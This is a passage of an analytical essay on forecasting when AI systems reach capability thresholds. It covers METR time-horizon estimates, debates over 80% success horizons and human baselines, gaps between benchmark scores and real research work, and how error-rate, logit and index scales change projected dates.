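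A model's chance of success on a typical task of a given length can differ from its average success rate on tasks of that length, because tasks that take people equally long can vary widely in difficulty for an AI. Suppose a model has an 80% chance on a typical one-hour task. Its chance might be 97% on an easier task and 35% on one that is harder by the same amount on the logistic scale, so its average over the three is 71%. The average is below 80% because an easier task can raise the chance by at most 20 percentage points, while a harder one can lower it by up to 80. When the chance on a typical task is 50%, the gains and losses are equal and the average is also 50%.

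Results vary widely between tasks in METR's data. Fithian found that in 83% of model-task pairs, all attempts had the same result, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent and succeeded at the predicted rates. Rerunning a model on a task it has failed therefore seldom helps.

Moss argues that the random task is the one that matters in practice, since people who give work to an AI don't get to choose tasks of typical difficulty. METR had estimated an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Moss's estimate was 21 minutes on typical tasks and 0.8 minutes on random ones. For the best models, the random-task horizon was about six minutes, which Moss found rather short but believable for an AI that has to get everything right on the first try.

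If the doubling time stays constant, Moss's one-month horizon at 80% success arrives in February 2029 for typical tasks and in October 2030 for random ones. At Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, that 20-month gap is 4.7 doublings, or a factor of about 25, which matches the ratio of 21 to 0.8 minutes. The delay of at most about a year in the post's summary holds only for the curves on which growth speeds up, where the gap is 10 to 14 months.

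Moss's tenfold correction assumed that METR reports the typical-task horizon, but Kwa disagreed in the comments. METR fits each curve to all attempts on all tasks, so the points near one hour include easy, typical and hard tasks. METR never calculates a typical difficulty for each length, so it could not produce the typical-task horizon. Kwa thinks METR's 80% horizons are, if anything, too short even for random tasks, because noise in the human times flattens the curve.

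Barry agreed with Moss that the random task is the right standard. But a statistical model needs an extra step to average over easy and hard tasks only if it represents their difficulty separately. METR's simpler curve accounts for the variation in difficulty by being flatter. Barry's own model, which was similar to Moss's and followed the random-task definition, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the best recent models.

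Barry suspected that his results differed from Moss's because of how the human completion times were obtained. Moss's analysis includes tasks whose lengths METR only estimated, while Barry calculated his horizons only for tasks with measured human times. If METR labels a four-hour task as one hour, an AI model that fails the task will seem unreliable on one-hour tasks, and Moss's method counts the labelling error as a real difference in difficulty.

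Moss conceded that it was wrong to say METR's method gives the typical-task horizon, but did not accept that it gives the random-task horizon either. Moss said it gives something else entirely, because it never averages over task difficulty. Moss agreed that a proper estimate would have to model the noise in the human times, but thought the public data contain so little information about that noise that the result would mostly reflect the modeller's assumptions.

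Fithian's later reanalysis supports Kwa and Barry on the main point. It defines the horizon as an average over tasks of a given length, which is the random-task meaning, and one of its models, like Moss's, explicitly averages over task difficulty. For the strongest AI systems, that model's curves nearly match those of a plain logistic fit. METR's approach therefore seems to come close to the random-task horizon without averaging over difficulty, and errors in the task lengths probably explain much of why Moss's figures are so much shorter.

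The disagreement shifts the projected dates by up to 19 months. Kwa read Moss's 80% horizons for Opus 4.5 as around 110 minutes on typical tasks and 5 minutes on random ones, while METR's estimate is 42 minutes. If the 80% horizon doubles every 131 days, it reaches one working month in late March 2028 starting from 110 minutes, in late September 2028 from 42, and at the end of October 2029 from 5. If Barry is right that the true figure is about twice METR's, it gets there in mid-May 2028.

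### A threshold set by human reliability

People also fail long tasks, so requiring a fixed success rate may hold an AI to a higher standard than people meet. METR recorded how often its human testers failed, and a logistic curve fitted to their results falls with task length, as a model's does. The testers' 50% horizon was 98 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's 137 minutes. The curve puts people's chance of success at 22% on 16-hour tasks and, when extended, at about 7% on tasks that take a working month.

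*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes a different threshold: the task length up to which a model is more reliable than people. This is the point where the two curves cross. With *h* and *β* for the model and *H* and *B* for people, the odds of success are equal when (h ÷ t)^β = (H ÷ t)^B, which gives

t = (h^β ÷ H^B)^(1 ÷ (β − B))

GPT-5 was more reliable than METR's testers on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours and less reliable on longer ones, because its success rate falls more steeply as tasks get longer. When a model's horizon is defined as the task length at which its reliability drops to the testers' level, horizons doubled every 1.9 months for models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, compared with 6.8 months for the same models' 50% horizons. A one-month horizon, which in this post appears to mean 720 hours, would then arrive in December 2026 instead of November 2030,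 the date implied by the 50% trend.

The argument for this threshold is that a 50% success rate on month-long tasks doesn't test for human-level ability if people would succeed far less often. This argument depends on the human results, which METR considers weak because it did not give its testers enough incentive to finish long tasks. The post acknowledges this, and also that a fixed rate is the better standard for someone who needs a certain level of reliability regardless of what people can do.

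The crossing point is also very unstable. The formula divides by β − B, so as the model's curve becomes as flat as the human one, the crossing moves towards infinity. Opus 4.5's *β* was 0.58 against 0.55 for people, so the curves crossed at 444 billion minutes (over 800,000 years), where both success rates are close to zero. The flat curve was partly a weakness, since the post notes that Opus 4.5's fit was slightly worse than earlier models' on short tasks. A model with a steeper curve and the same 50% horizon would do better on short tasks but score lower on this measure.

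The author then assumed that properly motivated people would succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. On that assumption, Opus 4.5's horizon fell to 35.9 minutes, below the 39.4 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's later changes also have a large effect. Combining the original human curve with METR's TH1.1 figures for Opus 4.5 (320 minutes at 50% success and 42 minutes at 80%) puts the crossing at about 660 hours. This is only a rough estimate because it mixes two task sets.

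The projected date at which AI overtakes people at every task length changes much less. The author calculated it before Opus 4.5's results came out, using a curve on which growth speeds up without limit. With METR's human results, the date was early September 2026. Assuming instead that people succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks, it was late December 2026, and assuming 80%, it was mid-April 2027.

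## Reaching a benchmark threshold and doing the work

The worked example puts a one-month time horizon in early September 2027. That date could refer to any of four events, which a single trend line runs together:

- A company's best internal model, which only its own staff can use, reaches the threshold.
- A released model reaches the threshold.
- AI becomes able to do the real work that the threshold stands for.
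- People hand that work over to AI.

METR plots time horizons against release dates, so the arrival formula gives the date when a released model reaches the threshold. Internal models reach it earlier. AI usually starts doing the real work some time after a released model reaches the threshold, and most of the disagreement is about how long after.

### How far internal models are ahead

Outsiders rarely see scores for unreleased models. One exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The report's main chart uses Anthropic's own version of the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a scale that combines many benchmarks into one score. LessWrong user dprkay noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that two unreleased models on the chart share dates with public ones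 and differ from them by 1.6 to 1.7 points. At the chart's trend of 29 points a year, that difference is about three weeks of progress, or a 12% longer time horizon if horizons double every 131 days.

This is one reader's inference, and it assumes that each pair consists of two versions of the same model. It also compares the quality of the versions, not how long Anthropic held a finished model before release. Safety work can lengthen that wait. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about AI use among its researchers, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, following a security incident. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. A training pause delays release by its full length, whatever the doubling time.

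The public also learns a model's horizon only some time after its release. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model and skips some releases. Its results page for TH1.1 listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a horizon.

### How benchmark tasks differ from real work

Clearly specified, self-contained tasks that a program can grade are fair to both people and AI systems, but most jobs have goals that no program can check. For example, a colleague might send back code that passes every test. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

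Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the original paper's list of other differences. METR's tasks involve no other agents to work with or compete against, seldom limit resources, rarely penalize a single mistake, and take place in environments that change only when the AI acts. METR divided these differences into 16 "messiness" factors and scored its tasks on them. On the messier half, no model up to early 2025 succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been METR's main result. This success rate can't be converted into a delay, though, because it averages over tasks of many lengths.

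A model's time horizon is shorter when it is measured in the time of people who already know the code. On issues from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors who were new to it. Measured in the maintainers' time, Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes would be between 18 and 64 minutes. At 131 days per doubling, a horizon measured that way would reach any threshold 10 to 18 months later than one measured in the contractors' time.

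Lack of context affects short tasks too. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) asked why AI had not taken over email even though the best models had one-hour horizons and most emails take less than an hour to write. The models could write good emails quickly, but they did not know what the sender had discussed with the recipient in person, or which opportunities the sender cared about.

### Tasks that need judgment

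In November 2026, METR added tasks that depend on judgment and matter for automating AI research. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

A result of zero useful designs is hard to use in a forecast because the arrival formula needs a starting level. The result shows that the models were below METR's threshold, but not how far below. It also depends on what METR's own staff find useful.

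Earlier tests had shown a similar gap between one model's results on software tasks and its performance on open-ended research. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. But on an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

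The split is partly due to how companies train models. Reinforcement learning works well where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply when success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

### What companies measure in their own work

OpenAI has published success rates for the tasks that its researchers delegate to agents. In its September post, it describes using an AI agent to classify the outcomes and grouping the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The results in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up subtitled *The jagged frontier*, are for agents working without help. As The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports, success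 rose as follows:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better models may explain only part of this rise, because the mix of tasks changed over the same months and success varies widely between types of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. If researchers split their requests evenly between these two types, the average success rate would be 52%. If 70% of their requests were of the easier type, it would be 63%, with no improvement in the models.

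Whether an agent counts as able to do the work also depends on how much help it may receive. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the same post, it reported that over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. This is consistent with the definition of an intern, which allows for human direction, but the system would not yet suit someone who wants to leave an agent alone for a day.

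### Naam's comparison

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam estimates METR-style time horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the estimates for matching models are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, which Naam takes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

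Naam also estimates that the best model on 1 September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons work out to about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

The published OpenAI figures give a similar result. If a typical task in each group takes 2.8 and 5.7 hours respectively, the geometric midpoints, a logistic curve like METR's through the October success rates has a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. So 12 minutes is a believable estimate of the 80% horizon for OpenAI's agents.

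The 26.7-hour figure is harder to believe. The reported 50% horizon was about 40 hours in mid-November, and with a doubling time of 3.6 months it would have been about 25 hours at the start of September. Earlier models' 80% horizons were 5 to 10 times shorter than their 50% horizons, which would put the best model's 80% horizon at 2.5 to 5 hours. That is still 12 to 25 times OpenAI's internal figure, but much of the 133-fold gap seems to come from converting index scores into horizons.

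The first of the three objections Naam responds to is that the index may not be the ideal measure. The calculation above supports that objection more strongly for the 1 September figure than for the 33-fold ratio, which implies a benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published comparable data, so nobody outside the company can check. But to cancel a 33-fold gap, Anthropic's models would have to be five doublings ahead of OpenAI's, which is 22 months at 131 days per doubling.

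The remaining objection is that some real requests may be impossible. Nobody at a company checks in advance that a request can be fulfilled, while METR's tasks have known solutions or at least a defined pass mark. If 10% of requests were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the October curve's steepness, its 80% horizon on the possible requests would be nearly three times as long as the measured one, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to about 12-fold. If 20% were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. Comparing a benchmark with real requests at 80% success is therefore sensitive to the share of requests that are impossible.

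The gap is smaller at 50% success, where METR's reported figures imply a horizon of about 33 hours in mid-October, 15 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. If OpenAI's time estimates are for its own staff, who know their projects, the 5- to 18-fold speed advantage of METR's maintainers could account for nearly all of this gap.

### A constant gap or a widening one

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. Arrival dates depend more on whether the gap is growing than on its size today.

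Suppose the benchmark horizon is now *S* and doubles every *D* days, while the horizon on real work is *c* times shorter and doubles every *R* days. The real work then reaches a threshold *T* later than the benchmark does, by

delay = R × log2(c) + (R − D) × log2(T ÷ S)

If the two doubling times are equal, the second term is zero and the gap has the same effect as an error in the starting level. At 131 days per doubling, a constant 15-fold gap delays every date by about 17 months, and a 33-fold gap by about 22 months. If real work improves more slowly, *R* is larger than *D*, and every doubling between today's level and the threshold adds *R* − *D* days to the delay.

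The OpenAI percentages give a rough estimate of *R*. The table compares October's curve with one of the same kind fitted to the March figures. It also gives projected dates for a one-month horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks, at the pace since March and at METR's 131-day doubling time.

| Success rate | March horizon | October horizon | Doubling time | Working month at this pace | Working month at 131 days |
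|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5.0 months | late May 2029 | early January 2029 |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 2041 | early February 2030 |

At 50% success, performance on real work is improving almost as fast as on METR's benchmark, and each additional doubling adds only about three weeks to the delay. At 80% success, Naam's claim of a widening gap holds, and each doubling adds more than 14 months. Success rates on long tasks have risen a lot, but the fitted curve has become flatter, so the task length at which it reaches 80% has hardly changed.

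The 80% row is much less reliable. It extends a curve fitted to tasks of two to eight hours down to tasks of about 15 minutes. Rounding in the published percentages could also shift each 80% horizon by up to 30%, so the true growth over those seven months could be anywhere from zero to slightly more than a doubling. The changing mix of tasks affects both rows. The 2041 date illustrates how much a slow doubling time delays reaching a distant threshold, but it is a poor forecast.

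Researchers disagreed about this before the company data existed. In the comments on Ho's post, Kwa predicted that AI would find work closer to real economic tasks harder by a constant factor but improve at it at a similar rate. Another commenter expected slower improvement on benchmarks that track economic output more closely. The similar trends METR found across domains fit Kwa's prediction, but they come from benchmarks, so they don't establish how fast AI improves on work that no program can score.

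Witkin suggests the gap may widen because expertise saves little time on short tasks but may save much more on long ones. If so, a benchmark timed with experts would contain fewer long tasks, and its horizons would grow more slowly. Training that favors checkable work would also widen the gap if companies keep finding it easier to improve models on such work.

A forecaster who thinks the gap is constant should lower the starting level or raise the threshold, and keep the benchmark's doubling time. One who thinks the gap is widening should also replace the doubling time, and should trust the benchmark less for distant dates than for near ones.

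### Handing the work over

Even when an AI can do a task, people may take a long time to let it. Ho points out that fully automating email would mean recording many in-person conversations, dealing with the privacy and security problems this creates, and changing what people consider normal. Doubling a model's horizon does not speed up any of these changes.

Work can shift to agents quickly where staff have the best access to them and the most reason to use them. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and by October $2,400. Until June, agents at OpenAI worked fewer total hours than its researchers did. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and by October 5.7.

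Hours of agent work are a poor measure of how much work people have handed over to agents. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the running time produces 3.1 times the scientific output. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people set the research priorities. Researchers interviewed for the November post criticized the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

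Anthropic measures more directly how much work has been handed over to AI. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Work can also speed up much more than its results do. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that this increase required roughly a tenfold speedup of researchers' labor, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments and training. Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold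 speedup.

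## Error rates, scores and scales with unequal steps

A time horizon can keep doubling because nothing limits how long a task can be. Most benchmarks instead report the percentage of tasks a model solves, which can't exceed 100%. A score of 3% can double five times, to 96%, but a sixth doubling would pass 100%. A percentage score therefore has no constant doubling time, so the arrival formula doesn't apply to it.

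A saturated benchmark can't distinguish the best models from one another, and the floor causes the same problem for weak ones. As Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%. Some benchmarks have a higher floor. Guessing on four-option questions gives 25% on average, so a score of 26% is almost no evidence of ability. Benchmark designers can widen the range over which scores are informative, but *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that this involves a tradeoff, because a test with a fixed number of questions can't be sensitive at every level of ability.

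### The error halving time

Forecasters can get around the ceiling by tracking the error rate, the share of tasks that a model gets wrong. An error rate can keep halving without ever reaching zero. The error halving time is the time it takes to fall by half, and it replaces the doubling time in the arrival formula. With E for today's error rate, F for the error rate at the threshold and H for the error halving time,

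arrival date = start date + H × log2(E ÷ F)

The table starts from a model with 80% accuracy and uses an error halving time of eight months.

| Threshold | Error rate | Halvings from 20% | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 8 months |
| 95% | 5% | 2 | 16 months |
| 99% | 1% | 4.32 | 35 months |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 7.64 | 61 months |

Going from 80% to 90% takes 8 months, and going from 90% to 99% takes another 27, although the second gain is one percentage point smaller. Each further nine also takes 27 months, because it cuts the error rate by a factor of ten. Someone who has to check the model's work would probably find counting nines more natural than using the raw score, since a 99% model leaves a tenth as many mistakes to find as a 90% model.

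### Wrong answer keys

Benchmarks contain faulty items, which matter more as scores rise. If 2% of a benchmark's items have wrong answer keys, a perfect model scores 98%, so there is no arrival date for a score of 99%.

The fault is hard to see in advance. Suppose a model scores 80% on this benchmark and its errors on the sound items halve every eight months. Its measured error rate starts at 20%, of which 18 percentage points halve on that schedule and 2 stay constant. The score is 89% after 8 months, 93.5% after 16 and 96.9% after 32. A forecaster who fits an error halving time to the first 16 months gets 9.9 months instead of 8. The difference looks small, but the fit projects a score of 99% in month 43, when the actual score is 97.6%.

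If the faults and the guessing rate are known, a forecaster can correct for both. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this for WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, with the formula

corrected score = (raw score − guessing rate) ÷ (highest possible score − guessing rate)

On a four-option test where 98% is the highest possible score, subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing turns a raw score of 90% into 65 ÷ 73, or 89%. The correction is very sensitive to the assumed ceiling when scores are close to it. Without guessing, a raw score of 97% means an error rate of 1.0% on the sound items if the ceiling is 98%, but 0.5% if the ceiling is 97.5%. Half a percentage point of uncertainty about the answer keys can therefore change the estimated error rate by as much as a full halving time would.

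Real benchmarks can have more than 2% faulty items. Epoch AI's review of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of bug fixing, found evidence of an error rate between 5% and 10%. Scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, also seem to have hit a ceiling. Ten models from June to November 2026 have the same score, 98.5%, in the results table of ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks. They come from three companies, and their scores on the harder ARC-AGI-2 range from 89.2% to 95.8%. The table gives no reason for the tie, but faulty or ambiguous puzzles would produce one.

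### The logit scale

The error scale works well near 100% and badly near 0%. A model that goes from 1% to 3% solves three times as many tasks, yet its error rate only falls from 99% to 97%, which is 0.03 halvings. The logit scale treats both ends alike. It uses the odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures, and takes their logarithm:

logit = log2(p ÷ (1 − p))

At 50% the odds are even and the logit is 0. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1 and the logit is 2. The logit is −5.0 at 3% and 6.6 at 99%. These figures use base-2 logarithms. Statisticians normally use natural logarithms, which only changes the size of the unit. Near 0%, adding 1 to the logit almost exactly doubles the score, and near 100% it almost exactly halves the error rate.

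METR's logistic fit uses the logit transformation, and Ho and colleagues use its inverse, an S-shaped curve, to relate a model's ability to its benchmark scores. If ability rises at a constant rate and the S-curve describes that relationship correctly, the logit of the score rises in a straight line over time.

The forecast date depends on the scale used to extend the trend. Suppose again that a benchmark score took eight months to rise from 80% to 90%. If the trend continues in a straight line, the score reaches 99% about seven months later on the raw scale, 24 months later on the logit scale, and 27 months later on a log scale of the error rate.

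### One benchmark, four forecasts

ARC-AGI-2 is a good test of this because models crossed nearly the whole scale in 18 months. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* cited that result as evidence against very near-term artificial general intelligence (AGI). In early December, the highest score ARC Prize had verified for a commercial model was 37.6%, by Claude Opus 4.5.

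A forecaster in late November 2025 could have drawn a straight line through these two scores, six months apart, on any of four scales. The lines reach 90% and 99% on these dates:

| Straight line on | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the score (constant doubling time) | late January 2026 | early February 2026 |
| Logit | early May 2026 | early October 2026 |
| Raw score | late August 2026 | mid-October 2026 |
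| Logarithm of the error rate (constant halving time) | late December 2027 | end of July 2030 |

The first score above 90% in ARC Prize's table is 92.5%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6, dated 9 July 2026. The logit line's date for 90% was two months too early, the raw line's seven weeks too late and the error line's 17 months too late. The best score on 17 November 2026 was still 95.8%, so the logit and raw lines' dates for 99% were too early. The error line's date for 99% may still prove right.

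The error scale does poorly because both scores are in the lower part of the range. Between 3% and 37.6%, a model solves over twelve times as many tasks but makes only a third fewer errors, so the error halving time is more than nine months. Over the next six and a half months, up to the 89.2% of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the error halving time was 78 days.

Whether progress sped up depends on the scale. From the six months before late November 2025 to the six and a half months after it, progress became 3.7 times as fast on the error scale and 1.4 times as fast in raw percentage points per day. On the logit scale, progress slowed, as the time for the odds to double rose by about a fifth, from 43 days to 52.

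Near 100%, the choice between the error scale and the logit scale matters little. If the trend from June to November 2026 continues, the score reaches 99% in late July 2027 on the error scale, early July on the logit scale and early February on the raw scale. All three dates assume that at least 99% of the puzzles are sound.

### When the floor hides the trend

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into simple games without telling it the rules or the goal. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score among leading models was 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026) in *Research & Development World*. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. A line through the best scores from March and May slopes slightly downward on every scale, so it never reaches any higher threshold. Then GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% on 9 July, Claude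 Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.95% on 2 September.

Part of the jump comes from the scoring rule. For each level, ARC-AGI-3 divides the human baseline number of actions by the model's and squares the result. A model that finishes a level in ten times as many actions as the baseline scores 1%, and halving its actions quadruples the score. Scores are capped at 100%, so they don't reflect further gains, such as GPT-6 Astra using 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline in one test.

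The setup around the model matters even more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two setups. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, a provider adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. Depending on how much reasoning it was set to do, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard setup and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter.

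In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same kind of change for GPT-5.6. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, objected to setups built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he accepted general settings that every customer can use. ARC Prize now publishes results for both setups.

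By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the standard setup. With the adapter, models passed 90% on 2 September 2026. If the gain from 62.7% to 70.3% on the standard setup is extrapolated, models would reach 90% there in early June 2027 on the raw scale, early September on the logit scale and mid-November on the error scale. Two scores are weak evidence for a trend, but on all three scales the standard setup would reach 90% at least nine months after the adapter setup did.

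### Whether every doubling of the time horizon is the same step

Time horizons have no ceiling, so they avoid most of these problems. But Fithian and co-author Drew Nguyen refitted METR's results for 26 systems on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and found that equal steps on the logarithmic time-horizon axis need not be equally hard for an AI.

METR's fit assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises. Fithian and Nguyen kept the log-odds but let the data determine the shape of the relationship. In their main model, each AI system has an ability and each task has a difficulty, both estimated from the pattern of successes and failures. A flexible curve that never slopes downward, the same for all systems, converts human time into expected difficulty.

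The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 25-minute tasks are, on average, barely harder for an AI than 3-minute tasks. To check that the bend was not noise, the model was fitted repeatedly with a fifth of the task families left out, then used to predict the results on those families. Its predictions were better than those of a straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these systems' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

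This is why a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both have the same height on METR's graph. The first jump lies almost entirely in the flat region, so it takes only a small gain in ability. A forecast based on the speed of the first jump would put the second too early.

This affects METR's published trend less than one might expect. Fithian and Nguyen rescaled the abilities from their model, which are measured in log-odds rather than minutes, to the same range as METR's horizons. The two sets of values almost coincide, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. METR's straight-line assumption smooths over the flat region, so its horizons track ability on the whole task set better than they track the length of task a system can do. The nearly straight trend on METR's graph is therefore also nearly straight in ability. Fithian and Nguyen's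 paper does not dispute the exponential growth, and its models do not use release dates.

The dates in the worked example depend on the 2.5 doublings between TH1.1's longest tasks and a working month, a part of the curve that nobody has measured. If each of those doublings required half as much extra ability as the earlier ones, the working month would arrive about 160 days sooner, in late March 2027 instead of early September. If each required twice as much, it would arrive 325 days later, in late July 2028. Fithian and Nguyen think another flat or steep stretch beyond one day is quite plausible, and a straight-line fit would not reveal it.

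### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the argument against equal steps

The Epoch Capabilities Index was designed to escape the floors and ceilings of single benchmarks. Ho and colleagues give each model one number for its capability, and each benchmark one number for its difficulty and one for its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise from floor to ceiling. The expected score follows an S-curve:

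score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The data covered about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Few models had scores on every benchmark, but there was enough overlap to place all the models on one scale, much as chess ratings can rank players who have never played each other.

The research organization Epoch AI describes the scale of its Epoch Capabilities Index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and the scale has no maximum. When the index came out, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

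So the best models' progress looks like a fairly straight line on the index and an ever steeper curve in hours of time horizon. Gregory Lewis, one of the critics of METR's graph cited by Fithian and Nguyen, argued in August 2026 that these are the same picture with a different vertical axis, and that neither axis measures capability. Lewis wants a scale like Celsius, on which each degree is the same increase in heat, and argues that AI has no such scale.

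Lewis objects that the index's equal steps come from its assumption that scores on every benchmark follow an S-curve of the same shape, apart from position and slope. Other shapes fit the scores about as well and would space the AI models differently. Without any assumption about the shape, the scores show only which AI model is ahead, not by how much.

Lewis also thinks benchmark designers distort the scale by writing tests to separate the models available at the time. Lewis estimates that benchmarks released since 2024 are about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. If the S-curves don't quite fit, this difference could make steady progress look like a speedup.

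That matters because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the index rose by 90% in April 2024, and cited a 40% rise in the growth of METR's horizons that October. METR's task set similarly combines a suite of very short tasks with a suite of longer ones. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, the trend would bend upward once models had mastered the short ones. Lewis's idea would also explain why Opus 4.6's horizon fell when Barry counted its failures on short tasks as successes.

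Epoch AI instead links the speedup to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and improved about two to three times as fast as other models. It found acceleration in three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Lewis notes that WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, so it should show no artificial speedup. The result fits both explanations, and Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models.

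Time horizons do have a true zero and a natural unit, but Lewis finds that treating capability as proportional to minutes leads to absurd results. In the figures Lewis uses, Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719, so the step between these two releases would be larger than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty. Steady gains in ability would then produce exponential growth in horizons, which is also what one would expect from Fithian and Nguyen's near match between ability and METR's horizons.

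### What survives a change of scale

Lewis's argument undermines claims about how much better one model is than another, but its effect on arrival dates is narrower. The date on which a model first completes 167-hour tasks half the time is the same on any scale that keeps the values in the same order, whether the scale uses hours, logarithms of hours or index points.

Changing the scale changes the forecast, because a line that is straight on one scale curves on another. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, released 109 days apart, had horizons of 214 and 320 minutes on TH1.1. A straight line through these two values on the logarithmic scale reaches a working month in mid-June 2028. A straight line through them on a scale of minutes gains just under one minute a day and reaches a working month in 2053.

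The line in minutes fits the earlier models so badly that nobody forecasts from it. A forecaster therefore needs a scale on which past progress was regular and a reason to expect that regularity to last, but the steps on that scale don't have to be equal steps of capability. Lewis's point about benchmark design is more serious for forecasting dates, because a regular trend that partly reflects how people built the tests could end when they build them differently.

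The scales can also be compared directly by how many days off their projected dates were, since errors in points can't be compared with errors in logits. On ARC-AGI-2 at 90%, the raw and logit lines were off by far fewer days than the error line, but one benchmark and one threshold aren't enough to show which scale is best in general.

A threshold also needs a meaning outside the scale. Unlike a working month, a score of 175 on the index has none, so a forecaster who uses the index has to convert the score into something people care about. At 5 points per doubling, a 10-point error in that conversion moves the date by two doublings, or 262 days at 131 days per doubling.

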